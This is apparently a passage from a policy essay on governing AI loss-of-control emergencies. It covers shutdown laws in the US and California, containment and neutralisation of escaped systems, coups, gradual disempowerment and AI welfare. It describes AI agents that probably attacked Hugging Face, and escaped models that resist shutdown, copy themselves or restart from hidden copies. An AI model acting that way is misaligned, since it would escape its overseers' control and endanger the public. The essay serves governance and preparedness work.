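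The AI Kill Switch Act would create this authority in the United States. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

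Broadband Breakfast's description of the bill suggests at least two more weaknesses:

- **Companies would have 15 days to report an incident.** According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A shutdown order is useless if nobody knows which system to shut down.
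- **The bill would cover a system only if an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.** A new model has no revenue from the previous year. Unless the rules treat successive models as one system, the newest and most capable ones could escape the law for months.

In late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before January. If Congress doesn't, his election as chair of the House Democratic caucus should help him get it passed later.

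California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has proposed a faster process. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that the state could order a developer to disable a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat, and the order would stay in force while the company appealed. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 48 hours, or within 24 if a catastrophe was imminent. They would also have to agree on procedures with cloud providers for halting training and disabling agents. Independent specialists would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The developer would have to act first, and the state would step in if the developer failed or refused. This division of labour is sensible because the developer knows its system best. But it is still a proposal, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, would have to get it through the legislature.

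China may be able to adapt its existing emergency system. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the country has had a unified framework for emergencies since the early 2000s, and a Chinese standards committee has recognised loss of control as a possible AI catastrophe. This doesn't show that any Chinese official could recognise or stop an escaped model.

More than two dozen US House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rapid-response body that will assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. It could be useful for learning from an incident, but a caucus can't order anyone to shut down a data centre.

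A shutdown order may also be impossible to carry out. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, so "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". Newsom's report also acknowledges that models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable. This objection is decisive for models with public weights, but weaker for a frontier model that runs only in data centres its developer controls. The power to shut down models in those data centres alone would still be worth having, especially in the months before anyone else has a comparable model.

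### Getting through a shutdown

Stopping an escaped AI system could itself do enormous damage. Gruetzemacher's measures range from isolating a few computers to shutting down national networks and, in the worst cases, the power supply. He divides the response into containment, which cuts the system off from what it needs to operate, and neutralisation, which removes it before people turn everything back on. Without neutralisation, the system could restart from copies hidden on other machines.

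He also treats accidents and adversaries differently. When several AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, an automatic circuit breaker may be enough, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. An AI system working against its operators may adapt to each measure, so officials need a planned series of increasingly strong measures, and authority in advance to use them.

Officials will hesitate to use any of these measures if they can't predict how much damage it would do. As an illustration, suppose they think an escaped system has a 5% chance of doing $2 trillion in harm, an expected loss of $100 billion. If a shutdown would certainly prevent the harm but cost $150 billion, they should leave the system running. If the shutdown would cost only $50 billion because hospitals, banks and food suppliers had tested ways to cope, they should order it. The power to order a shutdown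 is therefore more useful when people have prepared for one.

Gruetzemacher calls such preparation politically tractable because it doesn't require anyone to slow AI development or solve alignment. Much of it would also help in other disasters, but that can leave it without an owner. A hospital may see a network shutdown as the government's problem, while the government may expect the hospital to have a backup.

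Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relays an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have been rehearsing scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts power, water, finance or communications. The exercises also cover how to educate Congress after a major incident. These private rehearsals are worthwhile, but they won't provide hospitals with backup systems.

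Somebody also has to recognise the emergency. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* covers warning signs and severity levels, and argues that loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than all at once. If it does, officials may never get one clear moment to act, so they would need to agree in advance which signs justify which measures.

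### Coups, disempowerment and AI welfare

It is harder to tell who owns these items, partly because few people have worded them as tasks. "Prevent AI-enabled coups" is too broad to assign. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a narrower task: deciding in advance what a model should do in unusual, high-stakes situations. For example, a model instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president might receive a presidential order that seems unconstitutional. A developer could publish how its models should respond, and an independent evaluator could test whether they do. Existing organisations could do both jobs, so a map-maker can ask each organisation whether anyone there is working on them.

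MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that agreements to share power are easiest to reach before anyone knows who will win. A guaranteed 20% of all power and resources has the same average value as a 20% chance of getting everything, but most parties would prefer the guarantee. Once one party has won, it has no reason to share. The safeguards therefore need owners soon, while even the most ambitious politicians and companies could still lose.

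A shutdown power could make a coup easier, because a president who can disable any AI system by declaring an emergency could use that power against rivals or critics. A map should therefore place the requirements for shutdown and coup prevention next to each other, and whoever drafts the shutdown law should consult people who study coups.

Gradual disempowerment is the hardest of the ten to turn into a task. People might hand over one function after another to more competent AI systems, each time for good reasons, until they have little influence left. Gruetzemacher classes this as an accidental loss of control and recommends circuit breakers for accidents, but a circuit breaker needs a triggering event, and a change that takes twenty years may never produce one. A more workable requirement would be to measure regularly how much governments, courts and companies still depend on human decisions.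 A statistics office could do this, and a legislature could agree to review the results.

For AI welfare, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that sentient digital minds should at least be able to express their interests accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and say when they want to leave. Companies have an incentive to train models to do the opposite, such as denying they are sentient whether or not they are. Lloyd worries about a more immediate case, in which language models control video-game characters and players torment them for fun. Giving AI systems more freedom might reduce their reasons to deceive people, but it might also make it easier for them to take over, so MacAskill and Moorhouse think research into which rights would be desirable should come first.

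### What the open items have in common

Most of these gaps are between identifying a danger and acting on it. Researchers can describe loss-of-control scenarios and evaluators can report dangerous behaviour, but hardly anyone has the authority to stop a system or the duty to prepare for operating without it. Research is easier to staff because a funder can pay for it without anyone else's permission. The remaining work needs a legislature, a regulator, or a developer willing to accept limits on itself.

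Success in this work is also hard to show. A hospital that prepares for a network shutdown may never use its plan, and a rule against coups looks unnecessary as long as nobody attempts one. Officials and donors get more credit for a new evaluation or a published report, so these tasks tend to lose out on funding until something goes wrong.

Several items also fall outside the definitions that existing owners use. The Hugging Face attack happened before a release, so laws for products largely did not apply to it. A coup carried out with an obedient AI system falls outside the work of a team that looks only for misalignment.

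### Are all of these items needed?

Some people would wait and let AI solve most of these problems. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence would take over, making the other problems irrelevant, and that people could ask an aligned one for help. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems, such as those that nanotechnology may cause late in the process. They reject it for problems that will arise before AI can help, or that can no longer be solved by then.

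By that test, containment, shutdown powers and safeguards against coups all need work now, because less capable systems could already cause trouble. Rules for space seem much less urgent, since nobody is about to settle another star system. A small effort to influence them now could still be worthwhile, mainly because the chance may not come again soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to make major new agreements about space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years.

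Economic policy is more disputed. Brundage is confident that AI will eliminate many millions of jobs within a few years, but he acknowledges that other people expect those workers to find new jobs quickly. Anyone who expects this has little reason to plan for an economy without paid work. Both sides would still benefit from forecasts of which workers are at risk first, such as call-centre staff in developing countries, whom Brundage was especially worried about.

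The strongest disagreement is about emergency powers. The Cato Institute accepts that AI could cause a real emergency, but notes that many state laws define emergencies broadly enough to let a governor suspend regulations or commandeer private property. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters later limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. Cato wants objective triggers and limits on scope and duration before anyone uses such powers on AI.

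These limits still allow a fast shutdown. A law could let officials with specific evidence stop a system immediately for a few days, and require a court or legislature to approve anything longer. Newsom's proposal to keep an order in force during appeals would then need to give the order an expiry date, because otherwise a company could lose months of business to a mistaken order while waiting for a hearing.
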